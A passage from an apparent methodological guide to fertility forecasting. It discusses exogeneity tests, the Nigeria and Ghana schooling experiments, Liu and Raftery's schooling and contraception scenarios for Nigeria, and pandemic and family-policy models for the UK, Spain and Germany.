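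To look for such a change, a forecaster can estimate the coefficient separately for different levels of the TFR, or plot the model's errors against the TFR. If the effect varies, the coefficient should vary with it:

effect of one unit of schooling = b₀ + b₁ × TFR

Often there is too little data to estimate b₁ at low fertility, and the forecaster can then either stop the scenario or assume that the effect fades. Liu's coefficients come from countries with a TFR above 2.5. If Nigeria's TFR keeps falling by 1.6% a year from 4.8, it will reach 2.5 in about forty years, so almost half of a scenario to 2100 would fall outside the range of the data.

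### Three kinds of exogeneity

Econometricians discuss these problems in terms of exogeneity. A variable can be exogenous in one model and not in another, depending on what the researcher wants to learn, as Nymoen (2014) explains in *Exogeneity*, a university lecture. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1983) therefore distinguish three kinds of exogeneity.

Schooling is *weakly exogenous* if a researcher can estimate its coefficient from the fertility equation alone, without losing information by leaving out a model of schooling. It is *strongly exogenous* if it is weakly exogenous and past fertility does not help to predict it. Without strong exogeneity, a forecaster cannot project schooling first and then use the result in the fertility equation, because this year's births will change schooling in later years.

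*Super exogeneity* requires weak exogeneity and also that the coefficients in the fertility equation stay the same when a government changes how schooling is determined. It does not require strong exogeneity, because if the government fixes the path of schooling regardless of births, it no longer matters that births used to affect schooling.

| Use of the model | What schooling has to be |
|---|---|
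| Estimate the coefficient from the fertility equation alone | Weakly exogenous |
| Project schooling separately, then use it to forecast fertility years ahead | Strongly exogenous |
| Estimate what a new schooling policy would do to fertility | Super exogenous for that policy |

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the last requirement usually fails, because people change their behaviour when they expect a policy to change. Suppose a government has sometimes offered a baby bonus for a year or two. Couples who wanted a child anyway hurried to have one in time, so a regression gives the bonus a large coefficient. That coefficient describes past behaviour correctly, but if the government makes the bonus permanent, couples no longer need to hurry and the coefficient is too large.

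Nymoen states the strongest form of the Lucas critique, that super exogeneity never holds, but treats it as testable. Hendry and Santos (2010) propose a test in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*. They model the covariate on its own to find the years when it jumped unexpectedly, then add indicators for those years to the equation for the outcome. If the indicators are statistically significant, the relationship between covariate and outcome changed when the covariate jumped, and super exogeneity fails.

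The test is informative only if the covariate's average level has clearly shifted. In simulations with 100 observations, Hendry and Santos drastically changed every coefficient in a model for the last quarter of the period but kept the long-run averages the same. A standard stability test detected the change less than 13% of the time. When they shifted only the intercepts, by five times the standard deviation of the errors, the test almost always detected the change. A country that suddenly abolished school fees is therefore a much better place to test a schooling coefficient than one where schooling rose smoothly. Even a coefficient that passes has been tested only against the kinds of change that have already happened, which do not include the jump in schooling in Liu's target scenarios.

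Pearl criticizes this tradition, in which some textbooks call a variable exogenous if the parameters of its own distribution do not appear in the equation for the outcome. He writes the same distribution of two yes-or-no variables in two equivalent ways, and the definition makes the variable exogenous in one version but not in the other. In his view, super exogeneity is the absence of open back-door paths, which one can check on a causal diagram. A scenario builder can use the diagram to decide what to adjust for, and then run the stability test, which can show that the adjustment was not enough.

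### Natural experiments on schooling

A forecaster can take the effect of schooling from a study in which something unrelated to women's wishes changed how long they stayed in school, rather than try to remove every bias from national data. Osili and Long (2003), in *Universal Education and Fertility*, studied such a change in Nigeria. They report that only two regions had free primary schooling before September 1976, when the federal government made it free throughout the country. The reform mattered most for girls in the other regions who were young enough to benefit.

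The comparison first subtracts the average births of older women from those of younger women within each group of regions, which removes lasting differences between regions. It then subtracts the result for the regions where the reform changed least from the result for those where it changed most, which removes changes over time that affected the whole country. Dividing this figure by the extra years of schooling, calculated the same way, gives the effect per year. Osili and Long (2008), in *Does female schooling reduce fertility?*, estimate that one more year of schooling reduced early fertility by 0.26 births.

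The estimate assumes that births in the two groups of regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the government also opened clinics in the same places at the same time, the 0.26 would include their effect. The estimate covers only early births, and the women may have had some of the missing births later.

Researchers have studied several other changes in schooling. Duflo and colleagues and Fujimoto, Lagakos and VanVuren (2025), in *Macroeconomic Effects of 'Free' Secondary Schooling in the Developing World*, cite these results:

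| Country | What changed schooling | Comparison | Result for fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Lower costs in upper primary school | Randomised trial | First births came later, with no catch-up in the next three years |
| Kenya | Admission to secondary school | Pupils just above and just below the exam cutoff | Fewer teenage pregnancies |
| Kenya | Free secondary school | Groups that the reform affected to different degrees | Lower fertility |
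| Malawi | Cash payments with conditions attached | Randomised trial | Lower fertility among adolescents |
| Cambodia | Scholarships | Pupils just above and just below the cutoff | No change, although schooling rose |

Most of these studies measured births to teenagers or young women. Few researchers have followed the women long enough to see whether they ended up with smaller families.

### The Ghana scholarships

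The trial in Ghana, which has run for longer than most, began in 2008 with 2,064 rural young people, aged about 17, who had passed the exam for senior high school but had not enrolled, usually because they could not pay. A lottery gave 682 of them scholarships that covered four years of fees. Wealth, ambition and ideas about family size could not affect who won, so the lottery closed every back-door path from the scholarship to births.

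Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2021) reported in *The Impact of Free Secondary Education*, from 12 years of data, that the scholarships had reduced women's fertility. The 2025 results from Duflo and colleagues are less clear. The last column of the table adjusts the p-values for the number of outcomes they tested.

| Outcome for women | Without a scholarship | Effect of the scholarship | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
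|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever pregnant by 2013 | 48.3% | −6.9 points | 0.039 | 0.188 |
| Unwanted pregnancy by 2013 | 39.0% | −6.7 points | 0.038 | 0.188 |
| Ever lived with a partner by 2016 | 49.8% | −12.1 points | under 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Number of children in 2019 | 1.33 | −0.15 | 0.065 | 0.243 |
| Number of children in 2022 | 1.77 | −0.14 | 0.177 | 0.300 |

The scholarships clearly delayed living with a partner, and probably delayed first pregnancies. The gap in the share of women who had ever been pregnant was close to zero until 2012, reached 10 percentage points in 2016 and had narrowed to 4 by 2022. Because the gap lasted long after the women left school, Duflo and colleagues reject the explanation that girls simply have fewer chances to get pregnant while they are in class.

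They also conclude that scholarship winners eventually caught up in the number of children, but the gap hardly closed. It was 0.15 children in 2019 and 0.14 in 2022, and it lost statistical significance mainly because the later estimate is less precise. The 95% interval for 2022 runs from 0.33 fewer children to 0.06 more. The women were then about 31 and had an average of 1.8 children, in a country with a TFR of about 3.4, so many of their births were probably still to come. The effect on completed fertility could be zero or several tenths of a child.

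To use the result in a scenario, a forecaster has to convert the effect of a scholarship into an effect of schooling. By 2022 the scholarships had added 1.46 years of education per woman, so

effect per year of schooling = −0.135 / 1.46 = −0.09 births

with an interval from about −0.23 to +0.04. This conversion assumes that the scholarship affected births only through schooling, and not, for example, through the money it saved families who would have found the fees anyway. The estimate is well below the 0.26 from Nigeria. But the Nigerian figure concerns births early in life and primary schooling a generation earlier, so the two results don't contradict each other.

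The same calculation for finishing school can be roughly compared with the international regressions. Scholarships raised the share of women who completed senior high school from 39.8% to 67.2%. For every ten extra percentage points, the women had on average 0.05 fewer children by 2022, with an interval from 0.12 fewer to 0.02 more. Liu and Raftery's coefficient for sub-Saharan Africa implies an extra fall of 0.12 in the TFR, at the edge of that interval. The measures again differ, and everyone in the trial had already finished junior high school, so it tested the stage after the one that matters most in Liu and Raftery's regressions.

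### From a few hundred students to a whole country

A trial estimates the effect of schooling on the people whose schooling it changed. The Ghanaian students had passed an entrance exam and lacked only the money to attend. A scenario with universal schooling would also include girls who failed the exam, who live far from any school or whose parents want them to marry at 16. These girls may learn less at school and so gain less access to the jobs that lead women to postpone births. But schooling could also affect their fertility more if they would otherwise have started having children very young.

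Fujimoto and colleagues estimated how a similar change in the student body affects economic gains. They built a model of Ghana's economy that reproduces the trial's results and used it to simulate free secondary schooling nationwide. Simulated GDP per person rose by about 2% in the long run, and by 6% when they gave the new students the same abilities as those in the trial. They did not run the same comparison for births, but the difference in GDP shows how much can depend on who the new students are.

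Some effects may shrink when everyone gets the same advantage. Among women in the trial who had a partner by 2019, scholarship winners were 7 percentage points more likely to have one with a tertiary education. If every girl finishes school, there will not suddenly be more tertiary-educated men to marry. The early gains in work came mostly from public sector jobs, which 10.4% of female winners had in 2019, against 6.3% of the other women. The number of these jobs doesn't rise automatically with the number of graduates. A national programme may also crowd classrooms or require less experienced teachers. But if most girls in a village marry later, the rest may find it easier to wait. A trial that spreads a few hundred scholarships across many villages would miss this effect.

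A forecaster can allow for these doubts by multiplying the trial's effect by a transfer factor k:

change in births per woman = k × effect of finishing school × rise in the share who finish

In Ghana the effect of finishing was −0.135 / 0.274, or about −0.49 births by age 31. If the share who finish rises by 20 percentage points, k = 1 gives a fall of 0.10 births. If the effect shrank as much as the gain in GDP did in the model, k would be a third and the fall would be 0.03. Nobody has measured k for fertility, so the scenario should use a range of values, including some above 1.

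The forecaster also has to specify how the effect varies with age. Permanently subtracting 0.10 from the TFR assumes that the women never have the missing births. The trial would also be consistent with lower birth rates up to the mid-twenties and somewhat higher rates after 30, in which case the number of births would fall and then partly recover.

The effect of schooling on population depends on child survival as well as births. In the trial, 94.7% of the children of women without a scholarship survived to age five, and the scholarship raised this by an estimated 2.4 percentage points. Fujimoto and colleagues take the effect on births to be zero, so in their reading the scholarships increased the number of surviving children, by about 0.04 per woman on these figures. If births instead fell by the point estimate of 0.135, there would be about 0.09 fewer surviving children per woman. A planner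 cannot yet tell from the trial whether more secondary schooling would make the next generation slightly larger or slightly smaller.

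## Worked case: schooling and contraception in high-fertility countries

The Ghana trial followed about two thousand students. Liu and Raftery (2024), in *Bayesian Projections of Total Fertility Rate*, instead estimate the effects of schooling and contraception from national histories, then project fertility assuming that governments meet two of the UN's goals for 2030. Liu's dissertation has a longer version that includes the coefficients, so a reader can follow a scenario from the equation to Nigeria's population in 2100.

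### The equation

For a country in Phase II, the change in the TFR from one five-year period to the next is

TFR(t + 1) − TFR(t) = −g(TFR(t)) + β₁E + β₂C + β₃G + ε(t)

where g is the expected fall from BayesTFR's double logistic curve. E is the change in the share of women aged 20–39 with at least lower secondary schooling, C is the change in the share of all women aged 15–49 who use modern contraception, and G is the percentage change in GDP per capita. All three are centred, which means that Liu first subtracts the change to be expected without any new policy, to avoid counting it twice. If the share of women with secondary schooling rises by 15 percentage points when the expected rise was 5, E is 0.10. A rise of only 2 points makes E negative, and fertility then falls more slowly than in the baseline.

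Each covariate has its own rule for the expected change. Schooling uses the probit rule described earlier, which starts from the current share. For contraception, Liu uses a separate model in which use levels off as it approaches a ceiling. For GDP, the expected change is the country's own average growth, so 10% growth over five years counts as zero in a country that usually grows by 10% in that time.

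Each covariate also has a second coefficient that applies only in sub-Saharan Africa, so the effect of schooling in Nigeria is the general coefficient plus the sub-Saharan one.

The model allows errors to be correlated among countries in the same UN region and period, as in Liu and Raftery's 2020 regressions. Otherwise, an unexpected change in fertility shared by five neighbouring countries would count as five independent pieces of evidence.

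### Two stages of estimation

Liu first fits the double logistic curves to 201 countries without covariates, using TFRs from 1950–1955 to 2015–2020. In the second stage, Liu keeps the resulting distribution of curves and estimates only the covariate coefficients and the correlation between neighbours.

If the curves and the covariate effects were estimated together, either could account for the same decline. In a country where schooling and fertility both changed quickly, a flatter curve with a larger schooling coefficient might fit about as well as a steeper curve with a smaller one. The curve's parameters would then lose their usual meaning, and the reference scenario could diverge from the UN's projections. Estimating in two stages keeps the forecast close to BayesTFR's as long as the covariates follow their expected paths.

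The disadvantage is that the method attributes any decline the curve can explain to the curve before it considers the covariates. If unusually fast growth in schooling helped to make a country's curve steep, the second stage does not count that effect, so the coefficients may be too small.

The second stage uses the 1,007 observations from 114 countries described earlier, all with a TFR above 2.5. A newer statistical model extends the figures on contraceptive use among all women back to 1970. Liu treats that model's median estimates as exact, so the second stage ignores their errors. The projections cover the 83 countries with covariate data and a TFR of at least 2.1 in 2015–2020. A few of these may already be below 2.5, outside the range of the data used to estimate the coefficients.

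In a simple check, Liu regressed the changes in fertility that the curves leave unexplained on the centred covariates, which accounted for only about 7% of the variation. A second version, in which the covariates multiply the expected fall so that schooling has its largest effect when fertility is already falling fast, accounted for about 6%. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, but the second would predict a much smaller effect in a country where the decline has only just begun.

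### The coefficients

This table gives the median estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean lower fertility.

| Covariate | Outside sub-Saharan Africa | Difference within the region | Sum for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | −1.90 (−3.16 to −0.61) | +0.99 (−0.77 to +2.71) | −0.91 |
| Modern contraception | −1.38 (−2.59 to −0.19) | +0.13 (−1.55 to +1.83) | −1.25 |
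| GDP per capita | +0.19 (+0.10 to +0.29) | −0.20 (−0.34 to −0.06) | −0.01 |

Schooling appears to have about half as much effect in sub-Saharan Africa as elsewhere, but the interval for the difference includes zero. If the estimates for the two groups of countries are roughly independent, the 95% interval for the effect in sub-Saharan Africa runs from about −2.1 to +0.3 for schooling and from about −2.4 to just below zero for contraception. The data are therefore compatible with extra schooling having no effect in the region where the scenarios matter most.

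In the 2020 regressions, contraception had a much larger coefficient than schooling, but here schooling has the larger one outside sub-Saharan Africa. The switch to figures for all women probably does not explain the change, because contraception also had a large coefficient when the 2020 regressions used such figures. Centring may explain it, since it removes the part of the rise in contraceptive use that was already predictable. A ministry should not rely on either ranking to choose between funding schools and funding clinics.

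### One step by hand

Two hypothetical countries, one in sub-Saharan Africa and one elsewhere, both have a TFR of 4.80. In each, the baseline's expected fall over the next five years is 0.40. Without a new policy, the share of women with lower secondary schooling would rise by 5 percentage points and modern contraceptive use by 4. With the policy, they would rise by 15 and 12 points, so E is 0.10 and C is 0.08. GDP grows at its usual rate, so G is zero.

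| Part of the step | Sub-Saharan Africa | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Current TFR | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Expected fall | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Extra schooling | −0.91 × 0.10 = −0.09 | −1.90 × 0.10 = −0.19 |
| Extra contraceptive use | −1.25 × 0.08 = −0.10 | −1.38 × 0.08 = −0.11 |
| TFR five years later | 4.21 | 4.10 |

The reference forecast is 4.40 in both countries, so the policy lowers the TFR by 0.19 in the African country and by 0.30 in the other. Both figures are imprecise. Based on the approximate interval above, ten extra points of schooling in the African country could change the TFR by anywhere from −0.21 to +0.03.

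Chance matters more than either covariate. The average 95% interval for one step in Liu's test was about 0.8 wide, so the TFR in the African country could easily be anywhere from 3.8 to 4.6. Each later step repeats the calculation, using the expected fall at the new TFR.

### The causal diagram

In Liu's causal diagram, schooling affects fertility directly and through contraceptive use, and the current TFR determines the expected fall. Adjusting for the expected fall and economic growth blocks every back-door path in the diagram from schooling and contraception to the next change in fertility. The equation already adjusts for both, so if the diagram is right, the coefficients on schooling and contraception are causal effects.

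The diagram leaves out child mortality and urbanisation. Liu assumes that child mortality works through the expected fall in fertility and urbanisation through GDP, because neither added much to the 2020 regressions once those variables were included. But a coefficient can also be statistically insignificant because the data are too noisy to reveal an effect.

The most doubtful assumption is that nothing else changes both the covariates and births. A government that suddenly builds many schools may also be enforcing a higher minimum age of marriage. Similarly, the coefficient for contraception partly reflects changes in how many children women want, which a programme that only kept clinics supplied would not bring about.

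Liu considers it an advantage for a measure to reflect both higher demand for contraception and better access to it. Such a measure suits a scenario in which both rise together, but it is less useful to a minister who controls only the clinics. Liu also acknowledges that the diagram may omit common causes or oversimplify the relationships. Centring offers some protection against omitted common causes, because a cause that produces only steady, predictable trends has little effect on the deviations from them. A sudden change in ideas about family size would still bias the result.

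### Five scenarios

| Scenario | Schooling | Contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Expected path | Expected path |
| Both goals, no unmet need | Universal lower secondary by 2030 | Unmet need reaches zero by 2030 |
| Both goals, 75% of demand | Universal lower secondary by 2030 | Modern methods satisfy 75% of demand by 2030 |
| Both goals by 2040 | Universal lower secondary by 2040 | Modern methods satisfy 75% of demand by 2040 |
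| Schooling only | Universal lower secondary by 2030 | No new policy |

Liu treats the scenario with no unmet need as an upper limit on what the goals could achieve. For the 75% target, Liu takes each simulated path of contraceptive use and finds the year in which it would reach 75% anyway, then uses that year's levels of unmet need and traditional contraception for 2030. If a path would not reach 75% this century, Liu uses its values for 2100 instead, so some simulations in this scenario may still miss the target.

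The schooling coefficient in the full equation leaves out the effect that schooling has on fertility through contraception. For the schooling-only scenario, Liu therefore removes contraception from the equation and estimates the coefficients again.

A scenario difference should come from a single model, but Liu compares the schooling-only results with the reference scenario from the full model. The problem is small, because centred covariates are close to zero when there is no new policy, so the two versions should give almost the same reference forecast. Running a separate reference scenario with the second version would show whether they do.

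### Results for Nigeria

The table gives median projections for Nigeria.

| Scenario | TFR, 2030–2035 | TFR, 2045–2050 | TFR, 2095–2100 | Population in 2100, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.42 | 3.56 | 2.23 | 757 |
| Both goals, no unmet need | 3.92 | 3.29 | 2.28 | 689 |
| Both goals, 75% of demand | 4.05 | 3.34 | 2.28 | 712 |
| Both goals by 2040 | 4.10 | 3.32 | 2.26 | 717 |
| Schooling only | 4.24 | 3.48 | 2.32 | 727 |

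Meeting both the schooling and contraception goals lowers the TFR in 2030–2035 by 0.50 births per woman if no unmet need for contraception remains, or by 0.37 under the milder contraception target. Meeting the schooling goal alone lowers it by 0.18. The definition of "universal access" therefore changes the result by 0.13, about 70% of the effect of the schooling goal.

If Nigeria meets the goals in 2040 instead of 2030, its projected population in 2100 is little different, at 717 million instead of 712 million. The TFR is about the same in both scenarios by 2045–2050.

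The intervals are very wide. For 2030–2035, the 95% interval for the TFR is 3.26 to 5.24 in the reference scenario and 2.72 to 4.81 with both goals met and no unmet need. The corresponding intervals for the population in 2100 are 320 million to 1.44 billion and 287 million to 1.32 billion.

Much of the width of these intervals comes from events that could happen in either scenario, such as an unexpected drop in fertility or a wave of emigration, so their overlap does not show how uncertain the policy's effect is. If a forecaster runs each simulation twice, with and without the policy but with the same chance events, most of this uncertainty cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The spread of the differences would then give an interval for the effect. Liu gives only the differences between medians.

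For the schooling-only scenario, the large overlap means that someone who knew only Nigeria's population in 2100 could not tell whether the country had met the goal. Liu infers from the overlap that the long-term effect on population might be negligible. It could be, but the uncertain coefficient for schooling in sub-Saharan Africa is a better reason to think so.

Liu also uses the same death and migration rates in every scenario, reasoning that the goals probably affect them much less than they affect fertility. In Ghana, however, the estimates suggested that more of the scholarship winners' children survived. If the same happened in Nigeria, the difference in population would be smaller than projected.

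### Results for sub-Saharan Africa

For sub-Saharan Africa, the median TFR in 2030–2035 is 3.83 in the reference scenario and 3.27 if both goals are met and there is no unmet need for contraception. The median population in 2100 is 3.97 billion (95% interval 3.14 to 5.07 billion) in the reference scenario and 3.39 billion (2.52 to 4.43 billion) in the other. If governments meet only the schooling goal, the median is 3.72 billion. If they also meet the 75% target for contraception, it is 3.48 billion, so schooling and contraception each account for about half of the reduction from 3.97 to 3.48 billion.

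The regional forecast is more certain than the Nigerian one because errors in different countries partly cancel. The upper limit of the reference interval is 1.6 times the lower limit for the region, compared with 4.5 times for Nigeria. The projections allow for correlation between countries that share a border, a region or a former colonial ruler. Leaving this correlation out would overstate how much the errors cancel and make the regional interval too narrow.

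Meeting the goals would reduce the region's population in 2100 by about 14%, but Nigeria's by only 9%. The regional figure may be slightly too low, because it includes no policy effect in nine of the 50 countries and territories. All nine, including Somalia and South Sudan, lacked covariate data or already had low fertility, and Liu projects them with BayesTFR.

### Why the fertility paths converge

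By the end of the century, Nigeria's median TFR is almost the same in all five scenarios. This convergence results from the structure of Liu's model rather than from the data. The covariates affect fertility only in Phase II, and every path that enters Phase III moves towards a long-run mean that does not depend on schooling or contraception. The scenarios would therefore converge even if, in reality, more schooling permanently reduced the number of children people wanted.

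The scenarios begin to converge before Phase III. The difference in median TFR between the reference scenario and the one with both goals and no unmet need shrinks from 0.50 in 2030–2035 to 0.27 in 2045–2050, when both medians are still above 3. At these levels, a country with lower fertility is further along its curve, where the decline is slower. Schooling also stops adding to the decline once nearly all women have finished lower secondary school. The scenarios with faster progress end the century with slightly higher fertility than the reference, perhaps because their paths reach a low point earlier and have more time to recover. Differences this small could also come from chance in the simulations.

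The opposite error may occur in the decades after a country reaches the schooling goal, when the projected fertility decline may be somewhat too fast. The baseline curve still includes the contribution of a normal rise in schooling, although schooling has almost no room left to rise. Centring does not correct this if the expected rise starts from the scenario's own level of schooling, because the expected rise is then also close to zero.

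Using a shared Phase III model is reasonable because little is known about the effect of schooling at low fertility. A forecaster could also run versions in which the long-run mean is lower or higher after a large expansion of schooling. Comparing the results would show how much the population projection depends on the assumption that the effect disappears.

The populations continue to differ because fewer girls born in the 2030s means fewer mothers a generation later, even at the same TFR. In Liu's projections, meeting both goals with no unmet need makes Nigeria's population smaller than the reference population by 8.3 million (3%) in 2035, 21 million (5%) in 2050 and 68 million (9%) in 2100.

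### Four years before the deadline

The contraceptive path in the scenario with no unmet need rises in a straight line from 2020 to 2030, so a country on that path should be well over halfway to the goal by the end of 2026, but few countries are likely to be. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (United Nations, 2026) counts only 36% of the 139 development targets with enough data as on track or making moderate progress. Another 49% are moving too slowly, and 15% are worse than in 2015. These figures cover all kinds of targets, not just schooling and family planning, but funding for both is under pressure. International aid, on which the poorest countries rely, fell by 23% in 2025.

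The 2040 scenario is now the more useful of the two, but it also starts from 2020, so a planner would need to rerun it from current levels of schooling and contraceptive use.

The baseline also needs updating, because Liu's projections use the UN's 2019 estimates and the UN Population Division's current edition dates from 2024. Nigeria's fertility may already be lower than Liu's reference scenario projects for 2030–2035. World Report Now's *Nigeria*, which compiles World Bank figures, puts the TFR at 4.38 in 2024, and StatisticsTimes' *Nigeria demographics* gives a projection of 4.21 for 2026, but the 2024 national survey found 4.8. The sources differ on current fertility by almost as much as meeting both goals would change it.

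The long-run forecast has changed even more. The UN's 2024 edition projects about 477 million Nigerians in 2100, according to Intelpoint's *By 2100, seven African nations are expected to rank among the world's most populous*. That is within Liu's interval but 280 million below the reference median, a gap about four times the effect of meeting both goals. If meeting the goals still reduced the population by 9%, the reduction would now be about 43 million people instead of 68 million.

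## Recessions and family policy in low-fertility countries

The scenarios for Nigeria can change the fertility forecast because schooling and contraceptive use still have a long way to rise there. In a country where 97% of women have finished lower secondary school, the share can rise by only three percentage points. Even with Liu's largest schooling coefficient, 1.90, which may not apply at low fertility, this increase would lower the TFR by less than 0.06. Modern contraceptive use has a similar upper limit.

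Changes in the timing of births can easily move the TFR by more than this. When the mean age at childbearing rises by a tenth of a year every year, a TFR that would otherwise be 1.50 is only 1.35. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* forecasts completed cohort fertility partly because it is more stable than the TFR. But a ministry planning school places for 2033 needs births by calendar year. The covariates for such a forecast have to be things that change quickly, such as unemployment, or that a government controls, such as childcare places and parental benefits.

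### Unemployment and births before and after 2008

Before 2008, most research found that births rose and fell with the economy, and that the falls were often short. Vanella, Greil and Deschermeier (2023) review this work in *Fertility Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Developed Countries* and think timing is the likely link. Couples who are unsure about the future wait, and many have the child once things improve. The transfer function shown earlier describes this kind of response.

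After the recession of 2007–2009, the pattern broke down in many countries. In the United States, births did not recover when the economy did, so a forecaster who had estimated lag weights from American data before 2008 would have wrongly predicted a rebound. In some other countries, births recovered quickly while the economy was still weak. Germany came through the crisis well and its fertility trend hardly changed, while in Hungary, Czechia, Latvia and Portugal fertility fell at first and then rose.

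One explanation is that the unemployment rate no longer measures what makes couples delay having children. People with jobs may still worry about short contracts, weaker welfare support, climate change or politics. Vanella and colleagues describe an Italian experiment that gives this idea some support. The researchers showed people invented press releases about how long experts expected the pandemic to last, and people who expected it to last longer were less inclined to have another child afterwards. The researchers measured intentions, not births. People's uncertainty about the future would also be hard to use as a covariate, because it is at least as difficult to forecast as fertility.

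How births respond to a recession also depends on who loses work. In Germany, highly educated women tended to postpone motherhood when their jobs were insecure, while women with little education often became mothers. Two recessions that raise unemployment by the same amount can therefore have different effects on births, and a single national coefficient averages over these differences.

### The UK pandemic scenarios

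In March 2021 there were hardly any data on births conceived during the pandemic, and no past event was quite like the pandemic. In *Scenario-based Fertility Projections Incorporating Impacts of COVID-19*, Berrington and colleagues (2021) therefore based the size of the fertility response on two earlier shocks.

They modelled a possible baby boom on the "pill scare" of 1977, when health warnings led many women in England and Wales to stop taking the contraceptive pill. Over the next three years, birth rates among women in their thirties rose by about 7% a year. The pandemic also made contraception harder to get and kept couples at home together, but it brought economic worries, so they assumed a rise of only 2% a year for women in their thirties. They modelled a possible baby bust on north-western Europe after 2008, where birth rates fell mainly among women under 30. They assumed a fall of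 5% a year for teenagers and 3% for women in their twenties.

They combined each assumption with two baselines, one in which birth rates stay at their 2020 level and one in which the trend of the previous five years continues. The table gives the results for England and Wales in 2023, starting from a provisional TFR of 1.60 and about 620,000 births in 2020.

| Baseline | Pandemic effect | TFR in 2023 | Births in 2023 |
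|---|---|---|---|
| Rates stay at 2020 level | Boom | 1.65 | 637,000 |
| Rates stay at 2020 level | Bust | 1.54 | 593,000 |
| Decline continues | Boom | 1.53 | 592,000 |
| Decline continues | Bust | 1.43 | 552,000 |

The choice of baseline changes the TFR by 0.11 or 0.12, which is as much as the choice between boom and bust.

According to the Office for National Statistics, births rose from about 614,000 in 2020 to 625,000 in 2021, then fell to 591,000 in 2023. Its first estimate of the TFR for 2023 was 1.44. That rate almost matches the lowest scenario, but the number of births matches the two middle ones. Both can be true only if there were roughly 6% more women of childbearing age than in the official population projection used for the scenarios, probably because of immigration. The scenarios also missed the rise and fall in births because each applies the same percentage changes every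 year.

Most of the fall in the TFR from 1.60 could be a continuation of the earlier trend, since the declining baseline gives a TFR of about 1.48 without any pandemic effect. The close match for the TFR therefore does not show that the pandemic caused a bust.

Vanella and colleagues looked for a pandemic effect in 22 countries. They forecast the following year from monthly TFRs for January 2008 to September 2020, using 10,000 simulations, and checked how often actual figures fell outside the 90% intervals. In 14 countries they found no significant effect. Six had fewer births than expected, most of them in the Mediterranean or East Asia, while Finland and South Korea had more. In all eight, births soon returned to normal, so they concluded that forecasts made before the pandemic still applied. However, their data are very limited for England and Wales and end in September 2021 at the latest,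 so the study could not have detected the fall in 2022 and 2023.

Their review also lists four paths, described by the demographer Joshua Goldstein, that fertility might take after a shock. Fertility can rise above its old level for a while (a boom), return to it at once (a bounce), recover slowly to somewhat below its old level (a whimper), or fall further before settling at a lower level (a thud). If a scenario specifies only the size of the initial drop, the baseline model determines which path follows. In BayesTFR, for instance, fertility in Phase III drifts slowly back towards the long-run mean after any shock.

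### Spain: a projection tied to a European benchmark

AIReF, Spain's independent fiscal authority, needs fertility projections to estimate future spending on pensions, health and schools. In a working paper for it, Osés-Arranz and Quilis (2018), in *Introducing Uncertainty on Fertility and Survival in the Spanish Population Projections*, set an unconditional projection beside a conditional one. They describe the birth rates of each year with a bell-shaped curve:

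f(a, t) = β₀(t) × exp{−[(a − β₁(t)) / β₂(t)]²}

Here β₀ is the height of the peak, β₁ the age at which it occurs and β₂ the spread of births around that age. The TFR is roughly 1.77 × β₀ × β₂, so a peak of 0.09 births per woman with a spread of 8 years gives a TFR of about 1.28. Between 1975 and 2015 the peak moved from age 27 to 33. The unconditional projection comes from simulating a VAR of the three parameters 1,000 times.

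For the conditional projection they add a benchmark. They take fertility in 15 European countries since 1971, extract the trend that the countries have in common, and use each country's score on that trend as its weight. Ireland and Italy together get almost a third of the weight, and Sweden and Finland about 1%. With these weights, the UN's projections for 2095–2100 average 1.83 children per woman. The benchmark has almost no influence on the first years of the projection and becomes fully binding in the long run. In simplified form,

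conditional TFR = (1 − w) × unconditional TFR + w × 1.83

where w rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Halfway through, a simulated path with a TFR of 1.30 would become 1.57. (Osés-Arranz and Quilis actually apply the pull to β₀ and not to the TFR.) The conditional projections settle at about 1.80.

This model's condition is a level of fertility. The model doesn't include causes such as unemployment, income or family benefits, so it cannot show how a change in any of them would affect Spanish fertility. The benchmark also depends on BayesTFR's assumptions about recovery, because the UN uses that model for its projections. The benchmark is even higher than the UN's figure for Spain, 1.72. Ciganda and colleagues point out that forecasters most often assume a recovery at very low fertility, where recoveries have been rarest. Spain's TFR has since fallen to about 1.1.

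The method could still produce a proper conditional scenario with a different benchmark. A forecaster might set the benchmark at 1.50 if childcare stays as it is and at 1.60 if coverage expands, and let the simulations drift towards one or the other. The forecaster would need separate evidence for the difference between the two benchmarks.

### Germany: policy variables in a principal component model

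Policy does enter the German model of Vanella and Deschermeier (2018), in *A Principal Component Simulation of Age-Specific Fertility*. Birth rates at neighbouring ages tend to move together, so they replace the rates at all ages with principal components, which are weighted sums:

P(t) = Σ λ(a) × z(a, t)

Here z(a, t) is the birth rate at age a, transformed so that simulated rates stay within plausible limits, and λ(a) is the weight for that age. The first few components capture most of the movement in all the rates. Policy then enters the equation for a component. In outline,

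P(t) = trend(t) + γ × policy(t) + u(t)

where γ is the policy effect and u is an error that persists from year to year. To get a TFR, the forecaster simulates the components, converts them back into birth rates and adds these up. A policy can therefore affect some ages more than others, which an equation for the TFR alone would not allow.

In Vanella and Deschermeier's median simulation, Germany's TFR rises from 1.6 in 2016 to 1.68 in 2040, with a 75% interval of 1.46 to 1.92. They also run two scenarios with different policy settings and conclude that the family and social policies introduced since the late 1970s have raised fertility.

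The policy effect is the weakest part of the model. It is estimated from a few decades of annual data for one country, where many family policies expanded one after another. If fertility was also changing for other reasons, attributing the change to the policies or to the trend would fit the data about equally well. Governments may also expand benefits because fertility is low, which would make the estimated effect too small. Germany's TFR had already fallen to about 1.35 in 2024, below the forecast's lower limit for 2040.

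Adding a policy variable to a forecast works better when the policy's future path is known and its effect is direct. *Population Ageing and Future Demand for Old-Age and Disability Pensions in Germany* (Vanella, Rodriguez Gonzalez and Wilke, 2022) presents a related model that uses the legal retirement age as its policy variable. German law has fixed its path up to 2031, and it directly affects pension claims. Family benefits have no such timetable, and their effect on births is much less certain.

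### What natural experiments found

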